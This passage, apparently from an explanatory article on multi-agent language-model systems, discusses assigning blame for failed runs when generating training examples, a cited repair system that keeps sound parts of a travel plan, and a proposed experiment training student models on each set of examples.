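A random choice among three agents is right a third of the time. At the invented rates, 100 failures would then produce about 13.3 examples from correct blame and 6.7 from wrong blame. That makes 20 examples, a third of them based on wrong blame, while the supervisor would produce 26.2, with 18 percent based on wrong blame. The researchers would need more than 700 failed runs for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference in the number of examples.

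Rerunning every agent avoids blaming the wrong one, but it can replace sound work. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps sound work. For example, when a travel plan exceeds its budget, the system keeps the route and transport and looks only for cheaper accommodation. Across 9,000 tasks, it achieved 84.8 percent accuracy, compared with 63.5 percent for Reflexion, a method based on written self-criticism, and 58.0 percent without repair. It also used 24 percent fewer tokens than Reflexion. However, the system also checks results throughout the run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping sound work.

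The researchers would then train a student on each set of examples and test it on new problems. Training on equal numbers of examples would show whether correct blame improves the examples' quality. Training on everything each version produced would show which version gives a developer the best student for the same cost. If trying again with every agent worked as well as trying again with the one the supervisor chose, developers wouldn't need the supervisor for this part of the training data.
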